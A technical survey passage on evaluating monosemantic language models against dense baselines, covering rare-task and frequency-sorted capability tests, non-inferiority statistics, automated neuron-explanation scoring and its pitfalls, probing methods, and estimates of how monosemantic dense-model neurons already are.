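No experiment has tested this prediction on monosemantic models, but a related one varied the size of dense models. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, posted by the interpretability company Goodfire in June 2026, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues added artificial tasks to the training text of five models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Each example consisted of two tokens from a set of 100 random tokens, followed by a third token for the answer. In one task, the answer depended on which of the two tokens came first in a hidden order. In the other, it was the sum of the tokens' hidden numbers in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. They held back half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so memorizing the examples would not be enough.

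Training ran for up to 210 billion tokens in about 50,000 batches. The most frequent version of a task appeared about 1,000 times per batch. The rarest appeared once every ten batches, or about once per 40 million tokens, for a total of about 5,000 examples in a full run.

Larger models learned tasks at frequencies where smaller ones failed, and they could also answer the held-back pairs. Total exposure only partly explained this. Huang and colleagues gave a model N examples every N batches, which kept the total the same for every N, and longer gaps still left the model with a higher loss on the task.

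They attribute this to interference during training, where updates from ordinary text overwrite what a small model has learned about a rare task before it sees the next example. They measured this with the cosine similarity between each update and the direction that would most improve the comparison task (0 means unrelated directions, 1 means the same direction). In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text alone had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09, so they kept disturbing the neurons that the task needed. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity was almost exactly zero, ± 0.02.

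Huang and colleagues also analyzed a simplified linear model with N dimensions. It keeps the N features with the highest value, defined much as above, and loses the rest, even when trained ten times longer. A linear model gains nothing from superposition, so this one behaves like a layer of N units with one feature each. By analogy, a monosemantic language model should resemble a narrower dense model and need rare tasks to appear more often before it learns them.

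A monosemantic model with spare units might instead retain rare tasks better than a dense one, because ordinary text seldom activates a unit that responds only to one rare feature, and so seldom changes its weights. Huang and colleagues didn't vary how monosemantic their models were, and they used only two artificial tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

Researchers could insert the same tasks into the training text of a candidate monosemantic model and its dense baseline at several frequencies, then find the lowest frequency at which each model gets halfway from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples. If the candidate needs ten times as many examples as the baseline, it is clearly weaker on rare tasks, even if the two models have equal loss.

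### Sorting facts by how often they occur

Testing a model's knowledge of real facts requires counting how often each fact appears in the training text. *LMEnt* (2025) provides these counts for a collection of 3.6 billion tokens. The counts cover more than 7 million people, places and other entities, and include mentions that use a pronoun or description instead of the name. *LMEnt* also includes dense models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters trained on the same text. Researchers can sort questions by how often the subject and the answer appear together. They could use the same counts to test a candidate monosemantic model trained on this text.

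An entity's popularity is a weaker substitute. *TailNLG* (2026), a test in three languages, classifies entities as common or rare partly by how many statements a public database holds about them. Language models were less certain about the rare ones, but the number of statements doesn't show how often a particular model saw an entity in training.

These tests aren't useful for comparing the smallest models. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that models with 163 million parameters can't reliably learn rare facts from natural text, so a candidate and a dense model of that size would both fail. The alternatives include inserted tasks and *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of rare words for models trained on 10 million or 100 million words, which groups the words by how often they occur in the training text. Models trained on the smaller collection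 did worse on the rarest words even when the number of occurrences was the same. Both models therefore need to train on the same text, because matching the frequency of each fact isn't enough.

Researchers can sort the questions into groups, each covering a tenfold range of frequency, and compare the gap between the two models across groups. If superposition explains the gap, it should widen as facts get rarer. A gap of the same size in every group would suggest a more general weakness, such as poor tuning. SoLU's slightly lower score on TriviaQA might fit the first pattern, but a single overall score can't show whether it does.

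### Choosing tests for models of 0.1 to 10 billion parameters

A test is useful only if the dense model does better than chance. Accuracy is often a poor measure for small models, because a model can raise the probability of the right answer from 1% to 10% without getting any more questions right. Bits per byte avoids this problem. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, reports that downstream results are much noisier than validation loss. It also cites earlier findings that bits per byte and averages over many tasks are often more reliable than accuracy on a single task.

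The table proposes a set of tests on that basis.

| Ability | Below 1 billion parameters | 1 to 3 billion | 7 to 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Inserted tasks and rare words | Questions sorted by frequency | The same, with TriviaQA and MMLU |
| Minor languages | Bits per byte in each language | The same | The same, with questions in each language |
| In-context learning | Loss on the second copy of a repeated random sequence | The same, with new tasks defined by examples in the prompt | The same |
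| Multi-step reasoning | Bits per byte on worked solutions | GSM8K, if the training text includes enough mathematics | GSM8K |
| Code | Bits per byte on correct programs | The same | HumanEval and MBPP, if the training text includes enough code |
| Long context | Loss at early and late positions | Finding a fact planted in a long text | The same |

Training data can matter more than size. The smaller dense model that Marchenko and colleagues trained does far better on GSM8K than Llama 2, which has five times as many parameters. Even at 8 billion parameters, scores on some tests remain close to zero. Steerling-8B solves 14 of the 164 problems (8.5%) in HumanEval, a programming test, up from 8 problems before its final stage of training. Its score on MBPP, another programming test, rose from 0.4% to 11%. It scores 8% on MATH, which has harder mathematics problems than GSM8K.

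Few tests are saturated at these sizes, but some barely separate the models. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, Steerling-8B and the six open models all score between 74% and 81%, although their overall averages are much further apart. MMLU separates them better, with scores from 46% to 66%, but it may be too hard for smaller models, depending on their training.

Comparisons of monosemantic models have rarely tested in-context learning or long context. Both abilities depend heavily on attention layers, which many candidates leave unconstrained. A candidate that constrains only its MLPs might do well on both while losing factual knowledge, so a good average over all six abilities could still hide that loss.

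### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Most people use models that have had further training to follow instructions, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It isn't clear whether a monosemantic model that matched a dense one after pretraining would still match it after this further training. No published comparison with a matched dense baseline seems to have included reinforcement learning. Guide Labs stopped at supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and left reward-based training to future work.

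Nakamura and colleagues offer indirect evidence from their mixtures of experts. They trained the models with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the models improved at GSM8K, but the ones with too many experts still did worse than expected from their loss. Taking the most common of 128 sampled answers didn't fix this either, so a weakness from pretraining can evidently survive both methods.

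Fine-tuning can also hide differences. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), fully fine-tuned models with clearly different perplexities all scored between 50.0 and 53.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Their ranking also no longer matched their perplexities. A tie after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that two models were equal before it.

A fair comparison would give both models the same examples and the same tuning effort, and test them before and after the further training. For reinforcement learning, both models also need to solve some problems at the start, because a model learns nothing from GRPO if every sampled answer is wrong. Researchers would then have to score the candidate's units again, because the training may change what those units respond to.

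### Comparing two models question by question

Showing that a candidate matches a dense model requires a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the candidate could be worse by more than a fixed margin. The usual statistical test checks only whether the two models differ. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends a non-inferiority test when a new model has some other advantage, such as being easier to interpret. Before seeing any results, researchers set the margin at the largest shortfall they would still call a match. They then subtract the dense model's accuracy from the candidate's and calculate a 95% interval for the difference. The candidate passes if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin.

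Both models should answer the same questions, because the ones that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show how this narrows the interval. If c is the number of questions that only the candidate gets right, b the number that only the dense model gets right, and N the total, then

difference = (c − b) / N, with a 95% interval of about ± 1.96 × √(f / N)

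where f = (b + c)/N is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right. Suppose there are 14,000 questions, about as many as in MMLU, and f is 20%. The interval is 1.96 × √(0.2/14,000), or about ±0.7 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent would give ±1.2 points if both models were right half the time.

A 20% share of disagreements is plausible but may be low. Kübler and colleagues found a share of 1.3% between two runs of the same model, and 21% between a model and a copy with half the entries in many of its weight matrices set to zero and some retraining afterward. Two models trained separately may disagree more often. If the share were 30%, the interval would be ±0.9 points.

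The table applies a margin of 2 points to four possible results, each with about 20% disagreement.

| Questions | Candidate minus dense | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Candidate passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 0 | −0.7 to 0.7 | No | Yes |
| 14,000 | −1.0 | −1.7 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 164 | 0 | −6.8 to 6.8 | No | No |
| 164 | −5.5 | −12.3 to 1.3 | No | No |

In the second row, the candidate is reliably worse, but by an amount that the researchers had agreed to accept. For example, *NOLLI* (2026), which compares how well models solve puzzles in English and Korean, reports significant differences of up to 4.8 points for four models, all inside a margin of 10 points. That margin would be far too wide for a claim that monosemantic models match dense ones.

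The last two rows show why "no significant difference" on a small benchmark isn't evidence of a match. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so even if the two models tie exactly, the candidate could still be almost 7 points worse. If it were truly 3 points worse, a test of this size would detect the difference only about one time in seven. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a separate verdict, "no difference detected", for inconclusive results like these. If two truly equal models disagree on 20% of questions, the test needs about 3,900 questions to give an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 2 points, and about 15,700 at a margin of 1 point.

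### Choosing the margin and checking the test

A margin should correspond to a difference that matters. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used 3 points for a set of 542 programming tasks, because moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one gained at least 5.2 points. Compressed models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters narrowly failed the test, with p-values of 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05. A near miss means that the evidence was insufficient, not that the models were inferior. Researchers can also report the smallest margin at which the claim would hold, as *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) does for equivalence, so that less depends on one cutoff. In the second row of the table, that margin would be about 1.7 points.

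The margin for monosemantic models could be based on compute. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) sets its margin at half the advantage that an established method has over a weaker one. Here the weaker model could be a dense model trained with half the compute. If that model scores 3 points below the full dense baseline on some test, the margin would be 1.5 points, and testing against it would take about 7,000 questions. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute, a candidate that passes has a compute multiplier of at least about 0.7 on that ability.

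This rule also excludes tests on which every model is guessing. On those tests, the dense model with half the compute would score the same as the full one, so the margin would be zero and nobody could claim a match. With a fixed margin of 2 points, any candidate would pass them, given enough questions. The original rule also widens the margin when measurements are noisy, which researchers should leave out because it would make small benchmarks easier to pass.

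Two controls would show whether the procedure works. A second dense model trained with a different random seed should pass, and the one trained with half the compute should fail. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses similar checks and cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true error were twice the reported one, the ±0.7 points in the example would become ±1.5.

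Variation between training runs adds further error. The formula accounts only for the choice of questions, so it can be used to compare two particular models but not two ways of building them. If the differences across five pairs of training runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval for the average difference is ±1.2 points, however many questions there are.

The candidate should count as a general match only if it passes on every ability, including recall of the rarest facts. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because each added test makes the claim harder to establish, but it does need more data. If a truly equal candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 26% chance of passing all six. Raising its chance of passing all six to 80% would take nearly twice as many questions in each test.

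## Scoring automatically whether a unit has one meaning

If a candidate matches the dense model's capability, researchers still have to check that its units are monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues had people rate neurons from their SoLU models, but only 60 per model. Large models have millions of units, so most researchers now use a language model to rate them. The resulting automated interpretability score measures how well a written explanation predicts when a unit activates, but a unit with several meanings can still score high.

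### Explain, predict and compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the unit's activation on every token.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, the passages that activate the unit most strongly. Ask it for a short explanation, such as "words about music".
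3. Give the explanation and some other passages to a second language model, the scorer. Ask it to predict where the unit activates, without showing it the true activations.
4. Measure how well the predictions agree with the true activations.

Step 2 shows the explainer very little of what the unit does. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes two common versions, one using the top five passages and the other the top 20.

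Bills and colleagues had the scorer predict a strength for every token, which is called simulation scoring. If a is the true activation and p the predicted one, the score is the Pearson correlation over all tokens in all the test passages:

r = cov(a, p) / (sd(a) · sd(p))

Perfect predictions give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues introduced two cheaper tests that ask yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads a passage and says whether anything in it fits the explanation. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer says whether those tokens fit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that detection scoring with open models costs about 150 times less than simulation with GPT-4. A common score for both tests is

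balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of silent passages rejected)

Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Some researchers instead report the AUC, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random passage that activates the unit above a random one that doesn't. Guessing also gives an AUC of 0.5.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies this kind of test to 100 random neurons from a transformer that lets only a few neurons be active at once, and to 100 from each of several dense models. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron and then classified 20 new passages, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that didn't.

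| Model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 0.667 |
| Dense, same validation loss | 0.605 |
| Smallest dense model | 0.565 |
| Guessing | 0.500 |

In these models, explanations predict the sparse neurons much better than the dense ones. The choice of neurons can't explain the gap of 0.26 at equal loss, because its 95% interval would be only ±0.12 even if scores varied as much as possible within each model. Width alone doesn't explain it either, since the wide dense model gains little.

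### One meaning in the top 20 examples, two below them

A high score shows that a unit is monosemantic only if the explanation is accurate, covers the unit's whole range of activations, and names one thing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes the aim of automated scoring as finding out whether a feature responds to a single coherent concept, but the tests measure only the explanation's accuracy on whatever part of the range the researchers sampled.

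Suppose a neuron activates on 1,000 tokens out of a million. It activates at strength 10 on 200 tokens, all about music, and at strength 2 on the other 800, half about music and half about tax law. The 20 strongest examples are all about music, so the explainer writes "music". If the scorer applies this explanation without mistakes and the neuron activates on every music token, the score depends on how the researchers choose the activating examples.

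| Activating examples | Share about music | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest only | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sampled in proportion to strength | 78% | 0.89 |
| Sampled evenly from all activations | 60% | 0.80 |
| Sampled evenly from the weak activations | 50% | 0.75 |

*Sparse Transformer* uses the method in the second row. Simulation penalizes the missed meaning even less here. If the scorer predicts the right strength on every music token, the correlation over the million tokens is 0.96, even though the explanation misses 40% of the activations. Correlation depends on squared strengths, and the tax-law tokens contribute only 1,600 of the 23,200 total.

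The remedy is to divide the activations into bands by strength, show the explainer examples from every band, and report a separate score for each. The lowest band also needs a lower limit, because a neuron with a smooth activation function like GELU is almost never exactly zero. One fair rule would be to use the highest cutoff for which zeroing all weaker activations raises the loss by no more than a fixed amount, say 0.01 nats. That amount should be the same for both models, so that the scores don't leave out meanings carried by weak activations that affect either model's predictions.

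### "Cats or cars"

An explainer shown every band may well write "music or tax law", which raises the score to 1 even though the neuron still has two meanings. The problem is clearest in a neuron that activates equally on 500 tokens about cats and 500 about cars.

| Explanation | Balanced accuracy | Simulation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "Cats" | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| "Cats or cars" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second explanation deserves its higher score because it describes the neuron better. But this means we can't use explanation scores to count a neuron's meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026), a framework built to explain polysemantic neurons, measures its success with the same correlation.

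Forbidding the word "or" wouldn't help much, since the explainer could write "possessions that need regular care". This covers cats and cars, but also bicycles and houseplants, which don't activate the neuron. The extra breadth barely lowers the detection score because the non-activating passages used in detection are usually random text. If 2% of them mention another such possession, the scorer wrongly accepts those, and balanced accuracy falls only to 0.99.

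Boggust and colleagues point out that detection and fuzzing mainly penalize explanations that are too narrow. Another metric, clarity, penalizes those that are too broad. A language model writes new text from the explanation, and the researchers check whether the unit activates on it. Text about houseplants would show that the explanation above is too broad. A fair test needs both kinds of metric. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used a similarly strict standard, requiring a neuron to activate on all and only the text that refers to the stated concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

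To test whether an explanation describes one meaning, researchers could split it into its alternatives and score each one separately. Boggust and colleagues' structured language for descriptions makes the splitting easier because it has an explicit symbol for "or". But counting the alternatives isn't enough, because some may belong to the same meaning. One of their examples matches two colors joined by either "and" or "or", which is arguably a single construction. A judge who doesn't know which model the unit came from would therefore first have to merge related alternatives. The unit could then pass if one merged meaning covers, say, 95% of the activations in every band. The cats-and-cars neuron would fail, because its best single meaning covers only 50%.

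A low score is ambiguous too, because the explainer may have failed to describe a unit that does have one meaning. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found several cases of this when they labeled whole experts in mixture-of-experts models. One expert responds to verbs that follow words like "will" or "to". The explainer's examples included "defeat" and "dominate", and it wrote that the expert predicts verbs of achievement and overcoming. Every passage the scorer accepted did activate the expert, but the scorer accepted only 10% of the activating passages. Writing several explanations for each unit and keeping the best would reduce this problem, as long as the final score comes from new passages.

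### Good scores without reading the explanation

The test passages can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing runs for 500 random sparse autoencoder features stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of explanations. Most of the activating examples were 17-token windows cut so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. The silent examples had marks elsewhere. A rule of answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. If the marks on silent examples fell at random positions, the rule would score 0.880, still slightly above the language models.

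The data that OpenAI released with the original method has a different flaw. Each neuron's test set lists its five most activating passages first, followed by others. On 400 neurons, predicting activity on every token in the first five passages gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it can't have used this shortcut. But the shortcut doesn't distinguish between tokens within a passage, so a correlation of 0.160 is little evidence that GPT-4 can predict activity on individual tokens.

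To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary text at random offsets. On these windows, a commercial scoring model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the correct explanations and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among features. A scorer can therefore pass this check, and the difference between the two correlations is better evidence than the first alone. The choice of scorer also matters, since the open model Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.194 on the same windows and explanations.

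Chen did not find that these cues changed which features scored best, in a test of only 49 features and one scorer. The cues could still distort a comparison between two models. If a candidate's units usually activate on one token per passage and the dense model's on several, the scorer may be able to guess the answer from the number of marks more often for one model than for the other. For each unit, silent passages should therefore have the same number and pattern of marks as activating ones.

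### How much scores vary between runs

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same sparse autoencoder features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. They treat values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M and then for the larger Apertus-8B.

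| What they changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Choosing new examples from the same text changed the ranking of features almost completely under simulation and detection scoring. Fuzzing scores changed even when only the wording of the explanation changed. A list of a model's most monosemantic units is therefore not very reliable if it comes from a single run.

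Averages over many features were steadier. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four collections of text. Mean simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, so a gap of 0.1 between two models could come entirely from testing them on different text. Both models need to be scored on the same collection of text, with several independent draws of examples.

The final score must also come from text that wasn't used to write the explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's dense models lost more than their sparse ones on new text. They explain that more of the dense models' descriptions were near 0.5, the most that a description that applies at random positions would score on their test, and that some had passed on the original text by luck.

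### Probing with k neurons

Some measures avoid written explanations altogether. Herbst and colleagues used a method from earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues that starts from a known concept, such as "this token is a noun", and asks how many neurons are needed to identify it. They collected up to 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them with the concept and half without. For each neuron j with activation h, they calculated

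dⱼ = |mean of hⱼ with the concept − mean of hⱼ without it|

They kept the k neurons with the largest differences, for k from 1 to 64, and trained a simple linear classifier on those alone. They measured its F1 on held-out tokens. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of accepted tokens that have the concept and R is the share of tokens with the concept that the classifier accepts. If one neuron does about as well as 64, the model has a neuron that tracks the concept by itself.

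Across 12 models and 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and text formatting, single neurons in mixture-of-experts models often came close to the best achievable F1, while dense models usually needed several neurons. Mixtures that run a smaller share of their experts did better. Mixtral, which runs 2 of its 8 experts, beat its dense counterparts but scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) repeats the method with personalization concepts and also finds that mixtures score well above dense models when the classifier uses a single neuron.

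Herbst and colleagues matched the models on active parameters and chose pairs from the same family where they could. Only OLMo and Qwen3 appear on both sides of the comparison under the same family name, so most pairs also differ in training data and developer. They did not match the models on loss or training compute. Based on their published dimensions, the models also differ greatly in the number of neurons available.

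| Model | Parameters, active / total (billions) | MLP neurons | Layers or experts searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, dense | 1 / 1 | 131,072 | 16 |
| OLMo-7B, dense | 7 / 7 | 352,256 | 32 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, mixture | 1 / 7 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-4B, dense | 4 / 4 | 350,208 | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mixture | 3 / 30 | 4,718,592 | 6,144 |

The strongest comparison is between OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total parameters. OLMoE does better even though OLMo-7B uses seven times as many parameters per token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing reduces polysemanticity. But OLMoE also has three times as many neurons, and the comparison can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of having more neurons.

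The scoring may also favor the mixtures. For each concept, the researchers reported the best layer of a dense model and the best expert of a mixture, and they tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. An average expert in OLMoE receives one token in eight, or about 156 of the 1,250 test tokens. If every expert and every dense layer had a true accuracy of 80%, luck alone on samples of these sizes would make the best of 1,024 experts score about 10 points too high, and the best of 16 dense layers about 2 points too high. Choosing the best expert and layer on separate data would remove this bias, if the researchers did not already do so.

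Filtering by the router can also unbalance the test. A classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the tokens have the concept, but 0.95 when 90% of them do. An expert that specializes in LaTeX brackets would receive mostly LaTeX bracket tokens, so it would tend to be chosen as the best expert. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already partly sorted the tokens. Comparing each neuron with an always-positive classifier on the same tokens would show how much the neuron adds.

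This method gives good evidence of where a model stores a concept but weak evidence of what a typical neuron means. Monosemanticity requires each neuron to have one concept, and even a perfect result would show only that each concept has a neuron. Suppose a neuron activates on every noun and also on HTTP requests, which make up 2% of the other tokens in the test. Its F1 for nouns would still be 0.99. The method also looks for the best neuron for each of 58 mostly common concepts, so it leaves out nearly all of the model's neurons, as well as the rare features that superposition should affect most.

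### Comparing activation distributions

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how differently a neuron activates on different concepts. Their score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the distributions of a neuron's activation on two concepts, and M is their average, the distance is

√(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

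KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On five datasets, sparse autoencoders separated concepts better than the neurons of the two language models they came from, Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1.

This score uses the full distribution of activations, an advantage over looking only at top examples. However, well-separated concepts don't imply a single meaning. A neuron that activates at strength 3 on cats, 6 on cars and 9 on French text has a distance of 1 for every pair, yet it has three meanings. To test monosemanticity, the score would need to check that the neuron activates on only one concept. It also requires labeled concepts.

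An alternative that needs no labels is to measure how similar the inputs that activate a unit are to one another. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) tested this on image models and found that the result depends heavily on which separate model measures the similarity. Random pairs of images have an average similarity of 0.52 when measured with CLIP but 0.07 with DINOv3, and monosemanticity scores based on CLIP were consistently higher. Filus and Pokuciński instead propose counting how many other units these inputs activate in common. Researchers have not yet agreed on any of these measures.

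### When untrained models score as well as trained ones

A null control is a model or unit that should fail. For a language model, the obvious null control is a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had Llama-3.1-70B explain and score 100 features from each autoencoder, mostly by fuzzing.

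The trained and random models often got similar scores. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrow in the largest. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector in the trained model with random noise, using new noise every time the token appeared. Scores fell to about chance, so the test does not give everything a high score. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high detection scores for an untrained GPT-2.

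The likely reason is that a random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature that activates only on the word "river", and an explainer can describe it perfectly. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of the trained model, but not in those of the random models.

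These scores are for autoencoder features, not the model's own neurons, so they don't show that neurons in a random network would pass. Heap and colleagues expect that these neurons may well be polysemantic. Another score does separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the raw dimensions of three models. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights and 0.60 to 0.68 with random ones, and the random models had almost no features that passed the threshold.

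A unit that responds only to "river" has one meaning, even if the model never learned it. But if a candidate scores almost as high before training as after, its single-meaning units may come from the architecture, and they are weak evidence about whether learned concepts can each have their own unit. This is especially a concern for candidates like TopK LM, whose design keeps most units inactive on most tokens. The test should include the untrained candidate, the untrained dense model, and a measure of how many different tokens activate each unit.

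### Controls, sample size and choice of scorer

Random weights are only one of the controls that a fair comparison needs.

| Control | How to build it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | Candidate and dense architectures with random weights | Clearly below the trained versions |
| Swapped explanations | Give each unit the explanation of another unit | Chance |
| Rule without an explanation | Answer from the position or number of marks alone | Chance |
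| Merged unit | Add the activations of two unrelated units that passed | Classified as polysemantic |

Merged units show whether the test catches the failures in the worked examples. Adding two units at equal strength reproduces the "cats or cars" neuron, and shrinking one of them to a fifth of its strength hides the second meaning among the weak activations. If many merged units pass the test, passing it can't show that a real unit has one meaning.

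Researchers should mix units from both models in random order and present them in the same format, so that the scorer cannot tell which model a unit comes from. It is better to show each activation's strength band than its raw value, because long runs of zeros would reveal a sparse unit. The researchers should also fix the prompts, bands and pass mark before they see any scores, since they could otherwise adjust them until the candidate wins.

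The number of passages needed per unit depends on how rare a second meaning the test has to catch. With 10 activating passages, the test has a 60% chance of missing a meaning that accounts for 5% of activations. A 95% chance of seeing that meaning at least once requires 59 passages, or 299 if the meaning accounts for only 1% of activations. These numbers apply to each band separately. A scorer that misjudges 5% of passages would also report about three false exceptions in 59, so researchers need to measure its error rate on units whose meaning they already know.

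The number of units to score depends on the size of the difference the test must detect between the models. If about half the units pass, detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 390 units per model, and 5 points takes about 1,570. With four bands and 59 passages in each, the larger test requires about 740,000 judgments of activating passages across both models, which is practical for detection but not for human raters. The units should be a random sample from every layer, with units that never activate counted separately. A second sample, weighted by each unit's effect on the output, would show whether a few polysemantic units account for most of that effect.

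The same scorer has to rate both models, and it should not have been used to build either. If a language model labeled the candidate's training text, as in the system that Guide Labs used for Steerling-8B, a scorer from the same family may agree with the labels because it makes the same mistakes. Choosing a design for its high automated scores causes a milder version of this problem, because some of the gain will come from quirks of that scorer. The final test should therefore use a scorer from another developer that nobody used during development, and people should rate a few hundred of the same units blind to check its ratings.

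## How monosemantic the neurons of dense models already are

Suppose 90% of a candidate's neurons pass a scoring test. The candidate's design has achieved a lot if 35% of the dense model's neurons pass the same test, but almost nothing if 88% do, however little capability the candidate lost. In blind ratings by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, about 35% of dense models' neurons passed. Publications from late 2026 report a much higher figure, although they define a pass differently.

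### Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B

The best known of these is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata that Goodfire published on 15 October 2026 and revised on 30 October. Cammarata helped popularize the idea of polysemantic neurons in 2020 and started the OpenAI project in which Bills and colleagues explained GPT-2's neurons. He now thinks the early evidence was misread. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a recent dense model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

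A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In Qwen3-32B and most other current models, each MLP neuron multiplies two numbers that it reads from the input z:

a = SiLU(g·z) × (u·z), where SiLU(x) = x · sigmoid(x)

The first factor works as a gate that is close to zero when g·z is very negative and large when g·z is large. When the gate is open, u·z determines the sign, so the activation can be strongly positive on some text and strongly negative on other text. The neuron adds its output vector w to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second.

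Counting poles makes a model look more monosemantic than counting neurons does. A neuron that responds to French at its positive pole and to tax law at its negative pole has two monosemantic poles, but the whole neuron is polysemantic. If every neuron uses both poles and 10% of poles fail, then between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one failing pole, depending on how often both poles of a neuron fail. Some of the rest will respond to unrelated things at their two poles. GPT-2's neurons use GeLU, which never goes below about −0.17, so they have only one pole worth describing. A comparison between a candidate with ReLU neurons, which have one pole, and a modern dense baseline, whose neurons have two, would need a rule for the second pole.

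The estimate also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata acknowledges this, and adds that weak activations are mostly responses to related things. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When one of his tools reported unrelated jobs for this neuron, the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it used only earlier text. In the samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations, but those samples were small.

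### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from its original function to related ones, and then from those to others. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last meanings would call them unrelated.

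He traces the idea to 2021 work on CLIP, a model that connects images with text. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes a CLIP neuron that responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider", and Spider-Man. Most neurons in that model were readily interpretable, although many responded to several distinct kinds of input, so a neuron can be easy to understand without having a single narrow meaning.

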